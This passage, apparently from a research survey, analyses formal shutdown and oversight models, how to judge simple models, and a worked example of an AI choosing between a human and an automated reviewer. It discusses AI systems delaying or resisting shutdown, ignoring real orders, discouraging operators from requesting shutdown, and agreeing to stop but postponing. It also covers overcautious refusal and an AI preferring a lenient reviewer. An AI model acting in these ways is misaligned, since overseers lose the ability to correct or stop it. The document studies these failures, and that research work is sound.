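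The criticism is sound, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. With two possible lengths, the loss approaches half of what R could have earned, and with more lengths it can be larger. But the loss arises only when R can extend its own running time, the ability that worries safety researchers. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how likely an ordinary R is to resist shutdown and how much harm that would do.

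The neutral agent also delays shutdown in half of its runs. Having no preference for staying on is therefore weaker than wanting to obey, and the proposal relies on delay having a downside that R will not accept. Hudson adds that such an R treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown order as a certainty.

The proposal avoids Thornley's theorem, which applies only if R prefers one outcome of the button to the other. It relies on training that produces this unusual pattern of preferences and preserves it in new situations. Success in small grid worlds is little evidence that this would work for a system that plans over months.

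### Strict priority for shutdown

In their second paper, Benavoli and colleagues argue that a safe R needs uncertainty about H's values, the ability to represent options that H cannot compare, and a utility for obeying shutdown that no amount of other value can outweigh. Their argument for uncertainty is the one from their signalling game.

The second requirement covers people who seem unreliable only because someone has forced them to choose. If Alice can instead say that two hotels are not comparable, she keeps her usual one. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational H is then never worse than acting alone. This result is weaker than the original theorem because R may be unable to rank deferring and acting, in which case R takes no action.

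The third requirement is a response to Thornley's theorem. Benavoli and colleagues show that if the value of obeying a shutdown order is added to the value of the task, R must prefer being off when H has asked for shutdown and being on when she hasn't. They give R a bonus for being in the state she asked for. If each hotel is worth between −40 and 60, a bonus above 100 is enough for one booking. But ignoring an order could gain R as much as 1,000 over ten bookings, so no fixed bonus is enough for an unlimited number of tasks. An infinite bonus would make R useless, because infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 50, and R would have no reason to prefer a hotel worth 50 to one worth 10.

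Their solution is a strict ranking in which R first compares options by whether they obey the order and considers the task only to break ties. Utilities of this kind are called non-Archimedean. A designer who can limit the total value at stake could instead use a large enough finite bonus for obeying. A strict ranking also would not fix the example in which R skips a question now so that it can ask more later, because R would be trading one kind of deference for another.

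Learning the ranking from people's choices is difficult. If the data don't record whether H wanted shutdown, R learns to prefer being off, or being on, in every case. Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend building in the shutdown rule and learning only the value of the task. Their model gives R the correct instruction, but a real R would have to recognise it, which can be hard. In shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues, some models obeyed planted requests and others ignored real ones.

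Strict rankings also work badly when results are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must never kill and so refuses to drive, because every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider shutdown an easier case because the order is clear and people can prepare for its effects, such as by having a pilot ready when an autopilot switches off. But the same problem arises if R might miss an order. An R that ranks obedience strictly first would keep trying to reduce even a one-in-a-billion chance of missing one, and might never start the task.

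### When more autonomy cannot harm the human

In *The Oversight Game*, R and H choose at the same time. R either acts or asks, and H either trusts R or checks what it proposes. H can change the action or shut R down only if R asks and she checks, so her safety depends on R's willingness to ask.

The main theorem gives two conditions under which H does not lose when R gains by acting instead of asking in a given situation. First, the game must be a potential game. This means that whenever either player changes strategy, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as a single function that is the same for both players. H's payoff is then this function plus a remainder that depends only on R's strategy. Second, this remainder must not fall when R acts instead of asking, so H must get no separate benefit from being asked.

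Suppose R gains 3 by booking a hotel without asking Alice. The shared function then rises by 3. If Alice also saves time worth 1, she gains 4. But if, instead of saving time, she misses learning something worth 5 because R didn't ask, she loses 2 overall and the theorem doesn't apply.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give R and H the same payoff, but then the theorem shows only that whatever benefits R benefits H. A more useful result covers payoffs that differ slightly. If each player's payoff differs from a shared one by at most κ per round, H can lose no more than 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the value of each round relative to the one before. If κ is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, this limit is 40, so small conflicts of interest can add up to a large loss when R is patient.

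The experiments used a shared payoff with a penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and checking. In a grid world, the experimenters placed lava on a route the agent had already learned. The simulated human knew nothing about the task and could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. After training, the agent asked near the lava and never entered it in the test runs. The two players asked and checked 28.2% of the time, down from about half.

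A second experiment used 144 tasks for AI assistants, such as giving guests access to a smart lock when the instructions don't make clear who should get in. One language model played R and another played H. At risky steps, R asked 99.4% of the time and H checked 99.8%, while at safe steps the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%. This shows that two models can learn when to involve each other if the designers have already marked the dangerous steps and chosen the penalties. It is weak evidence about real supervisors, who have not trained alongside R on the same payoff.

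### Where each proposal would fail

| Proposal | What it repairs | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked objectives | Deference no longer needs a reliable H or shared information | Designers measure deference, honesty or impact wrongly, or R is too patient |
| Transformed goal | R need not be uncertain about its goal | The order comes through another channel, or disabling the switch pays |
| No preference between lengths | A useful R need not prefer staying on | Training does not produce the intended preferences, or delay costs nothing |
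| Strict priority | No number of tasks can outweigh a shutdown order | R does not recognise the order |
| *The Oversight Game* | R can learn over many rounds when to ask | R gains from something that harms H |

Carey's robot with the reversed sign is a useful test because the standard assistance game failed to make it defer. If the error affects only the task, a robot with ranked objectives still asks in the one-round game. A robot with a transformed goal still accepts an order sent through a designated channel, and one that gives shutdown strict priority still obeys an order it recognises. Thornley's robot would not give anything up to avoid being switched off, though it might avoid shutdown if it could do so without giving anything up.

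*The Oversight Game* offers the least protection against this error. If the shared payoff marks the risky path as safe, R has no reason to ask and H has no reason to check. The other proposals handle shutdown at least partly separately from the task, as Carey recommended. Designers who get the task wrong can then still correct R, but only if they got the shutdown part right.

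## How to build and judge a simple model of oversight

All these proposals rest on proofs or experiments in simple models, and earlier results reversed when someone changed one feature of such a model. Biologists, economists and philosophers have long argued about what people can learn from such models about the real world.

### Conclusions that survive different simplifications

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, argues that no model can maximize generality, realism and precision at once. Biologists therefore have to simplify, and may not know whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins recommends building several models that share one biological assumption but simplify the rest in different ways. If they all lead to the same conclusion, Levins calls it a robust theorem.

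Some conclusions fail this test. In a standard equation for population growth, a species that breeds faster can have a smaller average population, because a high growth rate speeds up the decline when numbers exceed what the environment can support. Levins points out that adding one term for predators can reverse this. If the environment supports 100 animals and predators remove 10% of the population per year, the population settles at 100 × (1 − 0.1/r), where r is the growth rate. The population is 50 when r is 0.2 and 80 when r is 0.5, so the faster breeder has the larger population.

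Other conclusions still hold when the model's assumptions change. *Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg, 2005) describes a simple model of predators and prey in which a pesticide that kills both increases the proportion of prey. This remains true if the prey's food is limited, or if predators can eat only so much. The model also predicts that both populations will rise and fall in regular cycles forever, but that prediction fails once the prey's food is limited. Researchers therefore have to test each of a model's conclusions separately.

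The conclusion that a confident R may overrule a human who makes mistakes is also robust. Researchers derived it with normally distributed beliefs, with uniformly distributed beliefs, with a fixed error rate, with errors that depend on the stakes, and with an R that first learns from the human's choices. The claim that an uncertain R always defers is fragile because it fails if the human answers at random.

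### When every model shares a false assumption

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement between models proves little. If one of the models is known to be true, whatever they all imply must be true. But if they are all false, or nobody knows whether any is true, their agreement doesn't make the conclusion true.

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that each model has a shared core and a part that varies. If the conclusion follows from the core combined with any of the variable parts, and those parts cover all the alternatives, it follows from the core alone. Modellers still need observation to show that the core is true.

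This reply leaves the shared core untested. Economists proved that several kinds of auction bring the seller the same average revenue, and the result holds under many variations. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) acknowledge in *Robustness analysis disclaimer* that it fails if the bidders' information is not independent. For instance, two bidders for an oil field may both rely on the same geological survey. Kuorikoski and colleagues accept that robustness gives no reason to believe a result that depends on an assumption known to be false.

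The robust conclusion about a confident R has the same weakness. All the models that support it assume that R maximises expected utility, so testing more belief distributions would not show how R would act if it made decisions differently.

*The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris, 2021) explains why agreement can seem more impressive than it is. If several bathroom scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the best explanation is that the person weighs 300 pounds, because that weight causes the readings. Models are not connected to the world in this way, so if five games all predict that R will resist shutdown, no actual robot caused them to agree.

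Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011), in *Buyer beware*, conclude that comparing models can help modellers discover ideas but cannot confirm them. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, defends a weaker kind of support. When a modeller derives a result without an assumption that once seemed necessary, the modeller has more reason to think that the remaining assumptions are responsible for it. To the objection that this is only logic, which a perfect reasoner would already know, Lehtinen replies that real modellers are not perfect reasoners and do learn from derivations. But by this account, a derivation alone gives no empirical support, so modellers still need separate evidence about real systems.

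### Worlds that could be real

Economists rely heavily on models that are obviously unrealistic. *Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) discusses George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, in which only sellers know how good their cars are. Each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so every sale could benefit both. But at a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. If owners' valuations are spread evenly from zero, those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. The same happens at any other price, so no cars are sold.

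Akerlof offered no data about real used-car markets, but Sugden thinks the model reveals something true. In Sugden's view, it describes an imaginary world from which people draw conclusions about the real one, much as they might infer something about one city from another. The inference is stronger if the imaginary world is credible, meaning it could have been real. Sugden adds, in a passage quoted in the University of Basel's *Introduction on Modeling*, that the assumptions must fit what people know about how causes work in reality.

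By this standard, the file deletion game is fairly credible, since software often has information about its code that users lack. The assumption that the human never makes a mistake is much less credible. The philosopher Uskali Mäki would instead defend such an assumption as a way to isolate one cause by removing the others, as a physicist might ignore friction. On this view, the off-switch game would isolate the effect of R's uncertainty by removing human error.

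That is a good reason to build the game, but it doesn't justify applying the result to real people. A model can safely ignore friction when friction only slows the ball a little. This model can't safely ignore human error, because even a 2% error rate reverses R's choice when R is confident.

### Critical assumptions and chameleons

*Economics Rules* (2015), by the economist Dani Rodrik, calls an unrealistic assumption "critical" if it matters to the model's conclusion. Whether an assumption is critical depends on the question. Suppose an economist assumes that many small firms compete to sell cigarettes, when in fact one firm controls the market. The assumption usually does no harm if the question is whether a tax will raise the price, but it can be critical if the question is what a price cap will do. A cap below the market price makes competing firms sell less, but a moderate cap can make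 a monopolist sell more, because it can no longer raise the price by restricting supply.

The importance of assuming that Alice never errs also depends on the question. The assumption is harmless when a model is used to study whether uncertainty can give R a reason to ask, but it is critical when the question is whether R will ask even when confident.

People often forget this difference once a result becomes well known. Pfleiderer (2020), in *Chameleons*, calls a model a "chameleon" if its assumptions have little connection to reality but people apply its conclusions to reality anyway. Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, quotes Pfleiderer's account of how this happens. An economist, Q, proves that X follows from certain assumptions. Others shorten this to "Q shows that X", and some start to treat X as a fact about the world. When a sceptic questions the assumptions, defenders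 answer that all models are unrealistic, or that X should stand until data refute it. People thus use the model to guide policy, but treat it as only an illustration when someone criticises it.

Press reports stated the conclusions of the off-switch theorem and Russell's coffee model without the conditions they depend on, which is the first part of this process, though neither case shows bad faith.

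Pfleiderer wants economists to filter out models whose assumptions conflict with what they already know before using any for policy. Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, object that economists should test such models rigorously against data instead of rejecting them in advance. They have a point, since a model with odd assumptions may still predict well. But economists have decades of market data, while nobody can yet observe how a far more capable AI system responds to an off switch. Filtering is the only protection against misleading models until researchers can run a test. Once they have results, as they do for shutdown requests to language models, those results should count for more than the realism of the assumptions.

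### Four things a model can show

Much of the disagreement about oversight games comes from treating four different kinds of claim as one.

| Claim | What it takes to establish it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Something is possible | One consistent case | An R that shares Alice's goals can do better by not asking her |
| A general claim is false | One case that the claim covers and gets wrong | An R uncertain about Alice's values does not always defer to her |
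| A guarantee holds under stated conditions | A proof | R never loses by deferring to a rational human who knows the value of the action |
| An effect is likely in practice | Evidence about how often the conditions occur and how strong the effect is | Deployed AI systems will often bypass their supervisors |

A single counterexample is enough to refute a claim of the second kind. The case where Alice answers at random refutes the claim that uncertainty alone is enough for deference. But this counterexample is almost no help in judging claims of the fourth kind. Suppose R asks Alice whenever it is uncertain and books without asking whenever it is confident. If it is confident about 2% of its bookings, it bypasses her on 2% of trips, and if it is confident about 90%, it bypasses her on 90%. The game is the same in both situations, so we can't use it to work out which one is real.

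A counterexample that requires people to behave quite unlike real people still disproves a universal statement, but it may matter little. Its importance depends on how plausible its assumptions are and how well the result survives changes to them. A contribution to the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* makes this point about models of diversity in groups.

It is a mistake to think that changing a condition of the off-switch theorem refutes it, because the change only shows that the guarantee doesn't apply. In Levins's terms, a person can use the same result as a prediction about a particular case, as a claim about what happens if nothing else interferes, or as a claim about the direction in which one process pushes. The off-switch theorem is reliable in the last sense. If Alice's answers are informative, R's uncertainty pushes it towards asking her, though the push may not be strong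 enough to make it ask.

### Rival views of good research

Alignment researchers disagree about how much effort to spend on such models. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave warn against assuming that a formal result will carry over to a real system, since the details they changed could easily change in practice too. The warning also applies to their own result, because giving the human one extra reply restored the AI's deference in their game. They accept this, and say that such changes could invalidate a prediction of resistance as well as one of obedience. But because the warning covers every result, it doesn't help a designer decide which ones to trust. For that, the designer needs to measure how much the model can change before each result stops holding.

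A commenter on their post doubted the plan of finding a formal design for a correctable system and then building an AI that follows it. The second step seemed especially hard, since developers train modern AI systems instead of programming their goals directly. Developers can still use a formal result to decide what behaviour to train for and test, but the result is then no longer a guarantee.

Christiano relies more on stories than on theorems. He proposes a way to train an AI system, looks for a plausible story in which it fails badly, and then changes the proposal until no such story remains. This method requires neither a finished theory nor a dangerous system to experiment on. Its main weakness is that a clever critic can invent a failure story for almost any proposal, so researchers may abandon methods that would have worked.

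In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, Worley (2018) gives a reason to accept that risk. Researchers lose some time if they reject a safe method, but they could cause a catastrophe if they accept an unsafe one, so they should choose assumptions that make the second error less likely. This argument is persuasive if rejection leads only to delay. But if another developer goes ahead with something worse in the meantime, rejecting a safe method can also end in catastrophe. A plausible story of how a method could fail is therefore a strong reason to investigate it, but a weaker reason to discard it when the alternatives could plausibly fail too.

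Proving a result about a small formal game can make hidden assumptions visible. Someone who says "the AI will stop if we tell it to" may never ask what the AI would infer from the order. Someone who writes down the game has to list H's possible replies, and may then notice that one is missing. However, a modeller can vary only what is in the model. If R has no move for misleading Alice, changing the payoffs won't reveal that it might mislead her. Kuorikoski and colleagues think this problem can be partly remedied by having many modellers work on the same question, because people with different backgrounds try different assumptions. This has helped with the off-switch game, where philosophers, roboticists and economists each removed a different assumption.

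Even the choice of what counts as one action is an assumption. In reply to the commenter, a co-author of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* noted that the original assistance game treats making paperclips as a single action, although a modeller could just as well choose running a factory or bending one piece of wire. Adding detail can also make a model less realistic. Levins gives the example of a model in which plants need "nutrients". Replacing this word with "zinc and magnesium" is more detailed, but it wrongly implies that nitrogen doesn't matter.

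Other researchers would rather experiment on trained systems. Experiments can reveal causes that no modeller thought to include, such as the ambiguous instructions in the Gemini tests. But they cover only today's systems, in situations that researchers can stage, and most shutdown tests so far would miss a system that discouraged its operator from requesting shutdown. The button models predict this kind of manipulation, which is a reason to use game models to guide the experiments.

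Critics also accuse both theorists and experimenters of confusing a symbol with what it stands for. If a language model writes "I would accept shutdown" and a researcher reports this as evidence of corrigibility, the researcher has measured only what the model wrote. Theorists can make the same mistake when they prove something about a variable named "off switch" and then describe the result as if it were about a physical switch. To avoid this, Turner writes POWER in capitals for the quantity in the theorems and argues separately that it resembles power in the ordinary sense.

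A system's words are evidence if its words and actions usually agree. Somebody has to measure that agreement, since some models in the *ShutdownMod* tests agreed to stop and then postponed stopping. An accurate report would state what the system said, what it did and how often the two matched.

These views conflict less than their supporters sometimes suggest. Formal games are good for exposing assumptions, failure stories for finding moves that the games leave out, and experiments for measuring the size of an effect. The main disagreement is about what to work on over the next year, which depends on whether researchers can already build systems similar enough to the ones they worry about.

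### A procedure for testing a model

The following steps combine Rodrik's test with Levins's comparison of models, and the last one guards against chameleons:

1. **List the assumptions**, including the moves that the model leaves out.
2. **Find the ones the proof uses.** If the proof works without an assumption, changing that assumption cannot affect the result.
3. **Vary each of these until the conclusion changes.**
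4. **Report the threshold**, the value at which it changes.
5. **Ask whether realistic values lie near the threshold.**
6. **Combine two changes**, since a conclusion may survive each one alone and fail when both occur.
7. **Name an observation that would count against the model.**

### Worked example: Alice or an automated reviewer

Suppose R can ask either Alice or an automated reviewer whether to book a hotel, and then has to follow the answer. The hotel is worth anything from −40 to 60 to Alice. She gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, and asking her reduces the payoff by 3 because of lost time. The reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, but asking it reduces the payoff by only 0.2.

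As before, an answer with error rate ε is worth 18 − 26ε, not counting the cost of asking. R's options are therefore worth:

- **Booking at once:** 10
- **Asking Alice:** 18 − 1.3 − 3 = 13.7
- **Asking the reviewer:** 18 − 2.6 − 0.2 = 15.2

R asks the reviewer. The conclusion to test is that this is also the better choice for Alice.

We assume that R knows both error rates, both costs and the range of possible values, and that errors are equally likely whatever the hotel is worth. We also assume that R can ask only one of the two, that there is a single booking, and that nobody tries to deceive the reviewer.

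**What the proof uses.** The reviewer is the better choice when

26 × (reviewer's error rate − Alice's error rate) < Alice's cost − reviewer's cost

Here the left side is 1.3 and the right side is 2.8. The value of booking at once doesn't appear on either side, so it affects only whether R asks anyone. The formula uses 26, the average size of U_a, as the average loss from a mistake, which is correct only if mistakes are unrelated to the stakes.

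**The first threshold.** With Alice's error rate and both costs fixed, R should switch to Alice when the reviewer's error rate exceeds 5% + 2.8/26, or about 15.8%. Designers can check the reviewer against this threshold fairly easily with a test on 100 hotels. A reviewer with a true error rate of 15.8% would make ten or fewer errors only about 7% of the time.

**A more realistic kind of mistake.** Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the booking is a disaster worth −1,000, perhaps because the listing is a fraud that empties Alice's bank account. The other 99% of cases are as before. Alice still misses 5% of disasters, but the reviewer misses a share d of them, which may differ from its ordinary error rate. The two options are now worth:

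- **Asking Alice:** 0.99 × 16.7 − 0.01 × 0.05 × 1,000 − 3 = 13.03
- **Asking the reviewer:** 0.99 × 15.4 − 0.01 × d × 1,000 − 0.2 = 15.05 − 10d

If d is 10%, the reviewer is still better, at 14.05. The conclusion reverses when d exceeds about 20%.

The reviewer's overall error rate is a poor guide to whether d is near a threshold, because disasters are so rare. Even a reviewer that missed every disaster would have an overall error rate of only 10.9%, well below the first threshold. A test on 1,000 random hotels would include only about ten disasters. With so few, a reviewer that misses 30% of disasters would miss at most one about 15% of the time.

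Existing experiments suggest that d could lie on either side of the threshold. The AI reviewer in Vaid's study caught almost every cheat, but the planted shutdown requests in *ShutdownMod* fooled one model most of the time and another not at all. Neither experiment involved hotel fraud, so designers would have to plant fraudulent listings and count how many the reviewer approves.

A fraudster who learns what the reviewer overlooks would write more listings of that kind. Disasters would then become more common, and the reviewer would miss a larger share of them.

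| Chance of disaster | Share the reviewer misses | Asking Alice | Asking the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 13.03 | 14.05 |
| 1% | 15% | 13.03 | 13.55 |
| 2% | 10% | 12.37 | 12.89 |
| 2% | 15% | 12.37 | 11.89 |

The reviewer is still the better choice after either change alone, but Alice is better after both. Someone who varied the assumptions one at a time would have missed this.

R may not notice the change either. If disasters have a 1% chance and R believes that d is 10% when it is really 40%, R keeps asking the reviewer. Alice then gets 11.05 on average instead of the 13.03 she would get if R asked her.

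**Letting R ask both.** Designers could drop the assumption that R asks only one. Suppose R asks the reviewer first, asks Alice only about hotels that the reviewer approves, and books only if both approve. If their errors are independent and disasters have a 1% chance, the results are:

| Share of disasters the reviewer misses | Reviewer alone | Alice alone | Both must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
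| 10% | 14.05 | 13.03 | 13.22 |
| 20% | 13.05 | 13.03 | 13.17 |
| 40% | 11.05 | 13.03 | 13.06 |
| 80% | 7.05 | 13.03 | 12.85 |

Requiring both approvals is rarely much better than asking Alice alone, but its value hardly depends on d, the number that designers find hardest to measure. It also saves Alice from judging hotels the reviewer has already refused. For a designer who doesn't know d, requiring both approvals is a better choice than using the reviewer alone, even though the original model favoured the reviewer.

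A critical assumption of the new arrangement is that Alice judges a hotel just as carefully after the reviewer has approved it. If the reviewer misses 40% of disasters and Alice relaxes, missing half of those that reach her, requiring both approvals is worth only 11.26, less than asking her alone.

Designers could test the model by showing Alice the same planted frauds with and without the reviewer's approval. If she misses more of them when she sees the approval, her errors are not independent of the reviewer's, and the last table is wrong.

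They could also test the model's account of R. The original version predicts that R will start asking Alice after it learns from a large test that the reviewer misses 40% of disasters. It also predicts that R will ask her if d stays at 10% but the cost of her time falls below about 2. If R keeps choosing the reviewer in both cases, it is not weighing errors and costs as the model assumes. It may prefer the reviewer for a reason the model leaves out, such as the reviewer approving more of its proposals.
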